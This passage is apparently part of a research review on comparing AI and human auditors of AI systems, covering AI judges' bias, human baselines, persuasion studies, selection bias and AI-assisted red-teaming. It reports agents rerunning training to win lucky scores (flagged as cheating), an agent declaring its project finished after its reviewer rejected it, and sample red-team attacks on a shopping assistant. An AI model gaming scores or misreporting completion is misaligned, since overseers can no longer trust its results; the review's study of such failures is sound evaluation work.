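The experts' list can also include things that aren't flaws. One revision added an instruction for solvers to give their answer as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the grader already accepted both. An auditor that sensibly ignored this would score lower on recall.

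Scoring an audit against a list of known faults can also be circular. On another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, the five models together found nearly all of 12 faults that the benchmark's creators had confirmed. But the audit itself had discovered those faults, so the result is little help in estimating how many others it missed.

If experts rate every finding from both the AI and the human reviewers, as in the study of *Nature*-family reviews, researchers don't have to treat either list as the answer key. This takes a lot of expert time, so researchers would like an AI model to do the rating.

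### Checking an AI judge against human raters

To check an AI judge, researchers usually have two experts rate the same findings independently and measure how often they agree. The AI judge then rates those findings, and the researchers see whether it agrees with an expert about as often as the experts agree with each other.

Kim and colleagues ran this check on the 908 criticisms with two ratings. Claude Opus 4.7, the AI judge, agreed with the first expert 87.9% of the time on correctness, 56.7% on significance and 85.6% on evidence. The second expert agreed with the first 85.8%, 59.9% and 88.0% of the time, respectively. By this standard, the AI judge was about as good as another scientist.

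A comparison between human and AI auditors needs a further check, because a judge can have good overall agreement and still favour one side. The simulated panels make this possible, since GPT-5.4 had judged all the criticisms in them:

| | Criticisms by humans | Criticisms by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts gave full marks | 43% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 gave full marks | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 gave full marks where the experts had | 58% | 79% |
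| GPT-5.4 gave full marks where the experts had not | 36% | 67% |

The experts' ratings put the AI reviewers 16 points ahead of the human reviewers. GPT-5.4's ratings would have put the AI reviewers 28 points ahead. GPT-5.4 approved two thirds of the AI-written criticisms that the experts had faulted, but about a third of the human-written ones they had faulted.

The instructions told the judge to ignore who wrote a review, but style still seems to have influenced it. The researchers read through its mistakes and found that it tended to reject human criticisms for loose wording and accept AI criticisms that contained precise technical terms. One human reviewer complained that the text didn't refer to several figures. GPT-5.4 rejected this because the paper did cite them, but both experts accepted it because the paper never discussed them properly. In another case, an AI reviewer claimed that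 a paper's method was mathematically impossible. GPT-5.4 accepted this, but both experts knew that the method dealt with the problem.

The bias may also differ between AI reviewers. Experts gave full marks to 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms and 50.2% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's, a gap of about 10 points. On the team's benchmark, which uses an AI judge, the figures were 88.9% and 53.4%, a gap of more than 35 points. The benchmark used a later version of the agent software, which could explain some of the change.

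Adding more AI judges would not necessarily help, because a majority vote would preserve the mistakes they share. Three AI judges agreed with each other on significance 85% to 89% of the time, but with the experts only 54% to 65% of the time.

Judges that match findings need checking too. Tu and colleagues manually checked every exact match behind their 83.3% and found no errors. With 65,704 pairs, the review study could check only a sample. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 missed 9 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 different ones. From these error rates the researchers estimated the true share of similar pairs:

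true share = (measured share − false-match rate) / (detection rate − false-match rate).

The judge called about 6% of pairs from two human reviewers similar. With a false-match rate of 3/94 (3.2%) and a detection rate of 61/70 (87.1%), the formula gives an estimate of about 3%. This estimate is sensitive to the number of false matches. With none instead of three, it would be about 7%, and with six it would be zero. The sample contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates were the same for them.

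Small error rates also add up when the judge searches a long list. It compared each AI criticism with about 23 human ones on average. If it wrongly matches 3.2% of pairs, then a criticism that no human made still has a

1 − (1 − 0.032)²³ ≈ 53%

chance of at least one false match, assuming the errors are independent. The researchers corrected the share of new AI criticisms for the judge's errors, but error rates measured on single pairs don't carry over directly to a search through 23 of them. The true share of AI criticisms that no human raised could therefore be higher than 26%.

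## Studies that recruit the strongest human experts

The top-rated human reviewer of each *Nature*-family paper was the best of at most three people an editor recruited. To compare AI with the best people available, researchers have to find those people, pay them well and give them time to prepare. Three studies from 2026 recruited experts for this purpose. They tested persuasion and AI research rather than auditing, but the same problems arise with expert auditors.

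### What a human baseline must report

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models, using a checklist they based on measurement research. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance based on them.

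A reader needs to know who took part, how many there were, how the researchers chose them, what they earned, how they trained, how long they had and what tools they used, because each of these can affect the human score and so the result of the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, also asks developers to disclose any differences between the human test and the AI test. If they summarise human performance with something other than the mean or the measure used for the model, they have to justify the choice.

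The three 2026 studies report most of these details. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study from Oxford and AISI, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI or human experts were better at changing strangers' minds. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked people and AI agents for training methods to make a model behave better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well people and models plan machine-learning experiments.

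| | Persuasion: elite debaters | Training methods: alignment researchers | Experiments: machine-learning researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 28 | 24 |
| How chosen | Reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition | At least a year in technical AI safety, and a paper on a relevant problem | Research experience directly related to the task |
| Pay | £30 an hour, about £159 each in bonuses, and prizes of up to £1,000 | $150 an hour | $119 an hour |
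| Preparation | Three weeks' notice, about 8 paid hours of research, about 5 practice conversations | No separate preparation reported | 4 to 16 paid hours of reading |
| Time on the task | About 18 conversations each | Up to 8 hours per idea | Up to 120 hours, including 40 hours of computing on one GPU |
| Tools | A chat window, with pasting disabled | AI could help find papers and write up the idea | An AI agent ran the experiments, but no AI help in designing or interpreting them |
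| Could they revise after seeing results? | Only in a second study | No | Yes |

The alignment researchers are a weaker baseline than the other two, although their credentials and pay look as strong. As the last row shows, they submitted ideas without ever learning how well those ideas worked, while the agents they were compared with could test one method after another.

Pay can affect experts' effort as well as their recruitment. The debaters' bonuses depended on how persuasive they were relative to the AI, so they had a reason to try hard in every conversation. The penetration testers in the Stanford-led study had no such incentive because they earned a flat fee.

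### The average expert, the best of a sample and the preselected expert

"Human performance" can mean the average of a group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits its purpose of finding out how close AI is to ordinary human abilities. That sample would be no use for judging an automated auditor, because few of those adults could audit a model. The average of a group of practising experts is more informative, since it estimates how well an expert hired by a company would perform.

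Researchers can also use the best result in a sample as the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn had at least two experts attempt each of their eight tasks and used the best attempt on each. This sets a higher standard than the average, but how much higher depends on the number of experts. With ten experts per task instead of about three, the baseline would rise even if the extra seven were no more skilled, because more attempts give more chances of an unusually good result. A best-of-sample figure is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size.

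The alternative is to select people for their skill and then test them again. Before the main persuasion study, 1,154 online workers competed in a four-round tournament lasting three weeks. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth back, and 87 took part in the main study. Luck must have helped some of those invited do well in the tournament, but it could not carry over to their results in the main study, which came from new conversations.

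The tournament winners shifted opinions by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for a representative sample of online workers. Natural talent is only part of the difference, because the winners also earned twice as much per hour, competed for larger prizes, knew the issues four days in advance and had held about 13 practice conversations during the tournament.

Credentials are a less direct way to select for skill. For a later study, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. They shifted opinions by 6.9 points, about the same as the tournament winners. The canvassers had no paid preparation and no live practice in the chat format, and their usual work is presumably spoken. The result therefore doesn't show that experience is useless, only that a strong résumé in a related task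 may be no better a guide to skill than a good record on the task itself. A famous security researcher who has never audited a language model could be a similarly poor choice for a best-human baseline.

### How the persuasion experiments worked

Each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A web platform then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, or to a control conversation with a chatbot about a non-political topic. The persuasion conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the position again. A persuader's score is how much further participants moved towards the position than the control group did.

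Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the competition records because neither side could choose whom to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also registered the design and main analyses before collecting data, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

| Human group | People | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
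| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (6.0 within their own study) |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | about 3.2 (4.1 within their own study) |

Against the first group alone, the AI would appear to lead by more than eight percentage points. Against elite debaters, the lead shrinks by nearly half, to 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1).

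The debaters had many advantages. They voted on which positions to argue, and everyone else had to argue the ones they chose. In the second study, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

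When the debaters are compared with the AI in the same study, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. The 4.6-point figure for the lead before coaching is not comparable with the 4.1, because it uses the AI's average over three studies rather than its score in one. The debaters improved by about one point, which could be chance (the interval runs from −0.5 to +2.5), so part of the narrowing apparently comes from the AI doing slightly worse in the second study.

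None of the 318 individual estimates by Hackenburg and colleagues exceeded the AI's average. The estimates cover 275 people, with the coached debaters counted twice. The highest was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the same two studies. Each person had only about 8 to 25 conversations, so a raw average would partly reflect luck. To correct for this, the researchers pulled each estimate towards the average of the person's group. Without this correction, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If every human were exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would be. Most were clearly worse, so chance would produce fewer than 16, but a few such results are still easy to get by chance with samples this small.

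The experimental platform may have put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. It disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, and it did not let them type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would face neither restriction and might lose by less.

### Holding the AI to human speed

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers added a version of the AI that roughly matched the debaters' response time and message length. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6).

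The lead therefore depends on how much the AI can write in the time. At a human pace, it was no better at changing minds than a well-prepared debater. The restriction changed both length and speed, so we can't tell from this result which matters more.

Even with the restriction, the AI wrote somewhat more than the coached debaters. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and theirs averaged 4.7. Multiplying turns by message length gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the restricted AI and 280 for the debaters, compared with about 1,900 for the unrestricted AI. But the restricted AI was told to be brief, while the debaters wrote as they liked, so its score may understate what a model trained to write short messages could do.

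Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it makes more factual claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims closely predicted persuasiveness, and the restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the restricted AI only tied with the debaters, who made far fewer claims. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. They must have made up the difference in some other way.

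The unrestricted result is still just as important, because nobody who uses an AI to persuade people will make it wait a minute and a half before each reply. Predicting how many opinions a campaign could change requires the unrestricted figure, and the source of the AI's advantage makes no difference to the people being persuaded. The restricted figure helps explain the result and predict when it will hold. Based on it, one would expect the AI to lose much of its edge on a platform that only allows short messages, for instance.

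The same reasoning applies to an automated auditor whose lead comes from sending thousands of prompts. Like success rates per attempt, a comparison that caps the number of prompts matters most when the target limits queries. It is also closer to the real job when a person has to read every transcript.

A fourth study tested whether the advantage in changing opinions extends to raising donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%. The study didn't include an AI limited to human speed, so its result doesn't separate the effects of speed and skill.

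The AI's lead also shrank over time. When the researchers contacted participants from the opinion studies again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A comparison made at the end of a conversation can correctly identify the more persuasive side but greatly overstate how large the difference will be months later.

### One untested idea against 150 tested methods

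Chen and colleagues chose ten faults in small language models, such as deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to the model and received a score, while reading the other agents' results. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed, averaged over several benchmarks so that failing to improve on any one of them gave a score of zero. A method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

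The 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. A second expert checked each idea, and the team then implemented it and trained the model three times with different random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

But the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas, whereas the agents had dozens more attempts if their first one failed. A first attempt at training a model often fails for a reason that its designer could fix in an afternoon. The best human proposal for deception describes its training settings as "starting values to tune", but nobody tuned them. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

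For this reason, Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. Under this division, people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also acknowledge that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since people at leading laboratories may have better incentives and more time and resources.

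A second experiment comes closer to testing the human ideas fairly. The team gave each of the 30 ideas to a new group of agents as a starting point, and compared these runs with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This time the agents could tune the human ideas, and the two sets of runs performed about equally well. Because the agents could also abandon a human idea after a fair trial, the experiment measures the ideas' value as starting points. It doesn't show how well they would have performed if their authors had developed them.

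The costs also differed. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding hardware. One human idea could cost up to $1,200.

### How the best of many attempts overstates a score

A second problem, which Chen and colleagues also point out, is that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Every score contains some random error, from the training run or the choice of test questions, and the highest score tends to be one whose error was favourable.

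Suppose that every method is equally good and only the errors differ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of *n* scores will on average lie this many standard deviations above the true value:

*E*(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below *x*.

| Number of scores | Average excess of the best one, in standard deviations |
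|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 2.6 |

If every method truly closes 20% of the gap and the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 10 methods will appear to close about 25% and the best of 100 about 27.5%, only because there were more tries.

The human scores benefited from the same effect, but much less. People had thirty ideas for seven faults, or about four per fault, and the best of four scores lies about one standard deviation above the true value. Averaging each idea over three training runs would reduce this to about 0.6. If people and agents had been equally good, and each agent method was scored on a single run, the agents' best score would still have been about two standard deviations higher. The size of that gap in points depends on the size of the random errors.

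Noise can't account for all of the agents' progress, because the methods differ in quality and the agents learned from their failures. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The bias casts much more doubt on the size of the methods' lead over the human ideas than on whether the methods work.

The agents also tried to exploit this noise. The team flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these cases an agent had rerun the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three for its fault, but none became the method that the study reports.

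The usual remedy is to choose the winner on one set of tests and score it on another. Chen and colleagues did this by using Petri, the automated auditing tool, to score a few methods from different places in the rankings. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winner lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking, with little or none from moving from there to first place. The comparison covers only four methods for each of two faults, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

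Selection can also reward real differences in quality between attempts. In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), which has no human baseline, models made eight attempts at each of 26 long engineering tasks. Taking the best attempt at each task instead of the average added between 13.7 and 18.3 points for the seven strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, rose from 54.6% to 68.3%. Some of these attempts really were better, but identifying them required the grader's scores. When the agent had to choose using the scores it could see while working, it kept about half of the gain.

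### Giving experts the same chance to experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn avoided both problems. In *TasteVal*, the person or model being tested only decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, writes the code and reports the results. Experts and models had the same limits of 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours of elapsed time, and both could revise their plans after every experiment.

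The comparison favoured the human experts, because the human baseline was the best expert attempt at each task, while a model's result was its average over six runs. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, still came out ahead with a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, meaning it needed about 17 hours of GPU time to reach a score that took the best expert 40. The interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks and results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, which the researchers treated as missing data rather than a failure.

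The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 in one respect, guarding against mistaking luck for progress. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied when nothing had changed, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Agents and experts had equal computing time, but an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's run cost $9,123, most of it salary. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that agents might do much better with the experts' budget. That depends on how much agents gain from additional time and money, and people have often gained more.

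### When the leader changes with the time allowed

RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Wijk and colleagues, compared AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. The agents did better at first but fell behind when both sides had more time. PaperBench (2025) found the same pattern when OpenAI's o1 and eight people who had or were pursuing PhDs in machine learning tried to reproduce published research. The model led early on, perhaps while the people were still reading the paper, but the people overtook it after 24 hours, so the winner depended on the time limit.

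These models are now old, but the pattern was still present in mid-2026. In July, METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people deliver more improvement for the money than an agent does. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR still describes agents as ahead on small budgets and behind on large ones, but warns that the horizon will look shorter on problems where other agents have already found some of the improvements.

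In *TasteVal*, three months later, the best model led the experts at the full 40 hours of GPU time. This is consistent with METR's finding, because the tasks and models were different and 40 hours may be too short for the experts to catch up. Newer models seem to make better use of a long run. 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their result after the first 30 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

The time limit can also change how AI systems rank against each other. In *OWE-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 under short limits and lower under the full limits of 4 to 18 hours. If a study compares people with one agent at one time limit, its result may therefore depend on the choice of agent, the limit or both.

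Agents also don't always use all the time they have. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents working on research projects each spent less than half of their budget for model fees. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. If an agent stops early and a person works until the deadline, they have spent different amounts of time under the same limit, so a study should report the time each side used as well as the limit.

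In *TasteVal*, people and models normally saw a score for each solution they submitted, so they could tell whether their last change had helped. An auditor looking for unknown faults usually has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so nobody knows how far their results would have fallen without them.

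## Experiments with AI-assisted auditors

An assisted auditor is a person who audits with the help of an AI system. This arrangement is common, and Anthropic's real audits use it, with a researcher reading the conversations that Petri produces. Comparing a person with an agent can't show how well the two would perform together.

Many "human" results already include AI help. Contestants in the live hacking contest could use an AI assistant that the organisers provided, and the experts in *TasteVal* had an agent run their experiments. To get a purely human result, researchers now have to ban AI tools and trust participants to obey. A ban makes the result easier to interpret, but less representative of how people work when they use AI every day.

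### Two tests of assistance

Let *H* be the score of people working alone, *A* the score of the AI working alone and *P* the score of the two together. Assistance can then pass either of two tests:

1. The pair beats the human alone: *P* > *H*.
2. The pair beats the better of the two alone: *P* > max(*H*, *A*).

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, call the first result augmentation and the second synergy.

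Suppose people find 30% of the flaws, the AI finds 60% and the pair finds 45%. The pair passes the first test and fails the second. A person who copied the AI's report would pass the first test by 30 points without contributing anything. The first test therefore shows whether auditors should have the tool, and the second shows whether the tool does better with an auditor than without one. The second test requires a group in which the AI works alone, which many studies lack.

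### Seventy-one auditors and a shopping assistant

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026) reports the largest experiment on assisted auditing so far. The researchers asked 71 students from one university course to find failures in an AI shopping assistant, such as dangerous recommendations or invented product details. Most had never red-teamed before. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it. To balance the effects of practice, 35 started without help and 36 with it.

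In the assisted condition, the students had three AI tools, which the researchers call Human-Agent Audit Collaboration. One suggested attacks, such as asking which supplements could replace a diabetic mother's medication. Another read the finished conversation and identified any failure and its severity. The third drafted the report. Students could edit or ignore anything the tools produced.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
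|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attacks, all auditors | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Different attack strategies per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Different product categories per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Different kinds of failure per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attacks rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median report length | 16 words | 52 words |

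With help, 30 students had a higher success rate and six had a lower one. The other 35 had no successes in either condition. The average difference is too large to be explained by chance (*p* < 0.001), so the assisted condition clearly produced more recorded successes, though it is less clear whether it produced more real successes.

### Who decided that an attack had worked?

No independent judge assessed the attacks. An attack counted as successful if the student concluded that it had worked, and GPT-5.2 extracted that conclusion from the student's notes and final report. But in the assisted condition, an AI tool had drafted the report using the failure detector's verdict, and students submitted 150 of 160 reports without editing them. GPT-5.2 must therefore often have been processing AI-written text to identify the student's conclusion.

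Park and colleagues acknowledge that the rise may partly reflect a change in how students judged the replies. This is more plausible because even attacks that students wrote themselves, without using the tool's suggestions, succeeded more often in the assisted condition (12.9%) than in the unassisted one (4.4%). That 8.5-point difference is roughly 70% of the overall rise from 4.4% to 16.5%.

Students may have learned from the suggestions and written better attacks, as several of them said. They may also have counted more replies as failures because the detector pointed out problems. Some of these could be real failures they would otherwise have missed, and others could be false alarms they accepted. The students who wrote their own attacks despite having help may also have been more skilled. Park and colleagues recommend that future studies have experts judge all the conversations without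 knowing which condition they came from, which could show whether the attacks improved or the students' judgement changed.

The order of the conditions could have made the measured effect too small. Students who began with help could reuse what they had learned when they later worked without help, which would raise the unassisted score.

### Wider exploration

With AI help, students tried more kinds of attack on more kinds of product. They also made 25% more attempts, which accounts for some of the 32% rise in the number of strategies per person. The small rise in the number of kinds of failure they looked for could be due to chance.

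The group as a whole gained less from the help than its individual members did, because the 71 students together had tried every strategy and looked for every kind of failure even without it. With help, more people tried each strategy, a median of 21.5 instead of 10. An organisation with one auditor would benefit from the help much more than one with a large crowd.

The tool's suggestions can also narrow a search. Twenty-four students said the tool helped them think of attacks they might not have imagined, but six said it made their ideas more like its own style. If thousands of auditors used the same tool, each might try a wider range of attacks while their attacks became more alike. The study was too short to test this.

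### How much did auditors rely on the AI?

The detector reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts. In 96% of those cases, the student recorded the same kind of failure, and in 81% the same severity. Together with the unedited reports, this suggests that students usually accepted what the AI had written. One student said that when working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

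These figures are hard to reconcile with the success rate. If students had accepted the detector's verdicts, the study would have counted about 275 successes, but it counted only 51. Either students rejected at least 224 of the verdicts while usually keeping the detector's label for the kind of failure, or the two measures record different things. The 96% is better read as agreement about labels than as agreement that the assistant had failed.

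High agreement also isn't necessarily a problem. Accepting a correct assessment saves time, and when the AI is the better judge, a person who overrules it will usually lower the pair's score. To measure harmful reliance, researchers would need to include assessments they know are wrong and count how often auditors accept them. Students with 12 minutes and little at stake may accept more of the AI's assessments than a professional who has to defend the report.

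The detector and the shopping assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share blind spots. If so, an auditor who relied on the detector would tend to miss the same problems as the assistant.

The experiment supports a positive answer to the first test, subject to the doubts about judging. It can't be used for the second, because the AI tools never worked without a student. Testing the tools alone would also have required a different way of scoring, because if the detector's own verdicts counted, the tools could have scored close to 89%, far above any student.

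### Eight reviewers and a paper with 36 errors

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that conducts scientific research and saves a record of every step. A separate audit agent can search those records and answer questions about them. In an experiment from November 2026, the team tested whether the audit agent helps people find errors in an AI-written paper about one of the system's projects. The experiment used known errors, which makes scoring more objective.

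The researchers inserted 36 errors that misrepresented the project's code or records. They then randomly divided eight machine-learning researchers into two groups of four and asked each participant to work for one self-timed hour. One group had the paper and the code but was not allowed to use AI tools. The other group also had the saved research records and the audit agent.

| | Without AI | With the audit agent |
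|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 | 14 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

GPT-5.6-Sol matched each finding to the list of errors without knowing which group had submitted it. In five runs, it gave the same answer every time for 53 of the 54 findings. The researchers decided the remaining finding themselves, along with another that conflicted with an earlier assignment. These matches are a much firmer basis for scoring than the students' own verdicts.

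The abstract reports that assisted scientists found 14 times as many valid errors. The unassisted group had only one match, so a second would have halved that ratio. With four people in each group, even a complete separation between the groups' scores, in either direction, would arise by chance about 3% of the time (2 of the 70 possible ways to divide eight people). The ratio also depends on the choice of errors, because the researchers removed the ones classed as easy, which unassisted readers would have been most likely to catch.

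The assisted group had both the AI tool and the research records, while the other group had neither. In an automated test in the same paper, GPT-5.6-Sol received 50 claims from a different project, half of which the researchers had falsified. On a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored 0.965 out of 1 with the research records and 0.268 without them. Some of the human reviewers' gain may therefore have come from access to the records, although few people could have searched them unaided in an hour.

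A finding counted as valid if it matched an inserted error. The two groups reported almost the same number of other findings, 20 without AI and 19 with it. Some of these may have been real faults in the original paper, so the shares of valid findings, 5% without AI and 42% with it, are minimum estimates of precision.

Even with the agent, reviewers found only about 10% of the inserted errors. The agent might have found more working alone, which would mean the human reviewers reduced its performance. The near-perfect score in the automated test is consistent with this, but that test supplied a list of claims to check, which is easier than finding errors in a whole paper. The study had no AI-only group on the human reviewers' task, so it doesn't resolve the second test either.

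People did help in individual cases. In one, the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency, and a reviewer pointed to a figure that suggested otherwise. The agent then found that it had confused two quantities and withdrew the claim.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Neither experiment can provide a result for the second test, but studies of other tasks can help. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, dated October 2026, combines the results of experiments from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. It expresses differences in units of standard deviation so that results measured on different scales can be combined.

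On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average assisted person did better than about 70% of unassisted people. But human-AI pairs did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

Only 171 of the 1,955 results (under 9%) could be used for the second test, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. The test is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because it compares them with the higher of two noisy scores, which tends to be too high. If the human and the AI were equally good and each score came from 50 independent trials, the higher score would be too high by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. That could explain part of the pairs' shortfall of 0.35, but not most of it.

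AI agents did nearly all the work of the meta-analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study. They also had a model from a different company re-examine 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the originals on titles and abstracts and 83% on full papers, where the disagreements came from papers it couldn't open. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but with only 30 papers checked, nearly 10% of all the papers could still contain such errors. The researchers note that different models may make the same mistakes. Their 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found the same pattern, so extraction errors are less likely to have produced it.

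The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are not a sound basis for predicting how an assisted audit would turn out. Auditing also differs from tasks that need a single answer, such as diagnosis, where a person and an AI who disagree have to choose and may choose wrongly. If they look for flaws separately, they can submit both lists. The combined list has at least as many real flaws as the better one, though it may also have more false alarms and requires the work of both. The second test should therefore be easier to pass for finding flaws than for deciding which findings are real.

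Assisted auditors lose some of this advantage if they let the AI replace their own ideas. In the shopping experiment, 33 of the 71 students used only attacks the AI had suggested. The meta-analysis found better results on both tests when people and AI divided the work. The studies with divided work may also have differed in other ways, so future experiments need to test whether the division caused the better results.

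Two studies of sabotage allow a comparison between AI-assisted humans and AI alone, and their results differ. In the sabotage game, a researcher working with Petri caught saboteurs that Petri's report missed. In the audits of AI safety research, AI-assisted humans did no better than the best AI auditors.

### Should automation replace red-teamers or support them?

In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that automation should strengthen red-teamers' skill and judgement rather than replace them. They compare red-teaming with content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from online platforms. Platforms automated moderation to save money and review more posts, and expected moderators to keep up without more support. Many moderators left, and some sued. The automated systems removed pictures of women breastfeeding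 and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar.

Zhang and colleagues draw three lessons for red-teaming. Tools should help people develop expertise, for instance through training that introduces disturbing material gradually. Tools should also leave people able to make meaningful decisions. Human testers should remain available for risks that depend on local context, which standard attacks may miss. The researchers don't oppose automation, and they suggest that AI could generate variations on attacks written by experts. But their case rests on an analogy and on research with content workers, so it doesn't show that red-teamers with this support find more flaws than automated ones.

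The main reply is that there aren't enough human hours, as Anthropic has warned. Park and colleagues also say a fixed group of auditors can't cover a generative model's practically unlimited inputs.

The classification in the shopping experiment has 35 product categories, 11 named attack strategies and 8 kinds of failure, which makes 3,080 combinations. Trying each combination once would take about 176 hours at the students' unassisted pace and about 141 hours at their assisted pace. Not every combination makes sense, but some would need many attempts, and a new version of the assistant would have to be tested again. AI help therefore does little to solve the problem of scale if a person still has to send every message.

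This reply is more convincing for finding possible flaws than for deciding which ones matter. When a detector reports a failure in 89% of attempts, someone has to check those reports, and running more automated attacks produces more of them. Human checkers can also reach wrong verdicts, as the unaided specialists in *DeepFact* did.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for an online marketplace. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." The practitioners wanted to know when the attack suggestions had last been updated, whether they had become repetitive and whether a successful attack could be repeated after a fix. Managing agents still takes red-teaming skill. Some of the practitioners worried that AI assistance would be a first step towards replacing the people who have that skill. No experiment has yet followed auditors long enough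 to show whether working with AI builds or erodes it.

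## How to run a direct comparison on model audits

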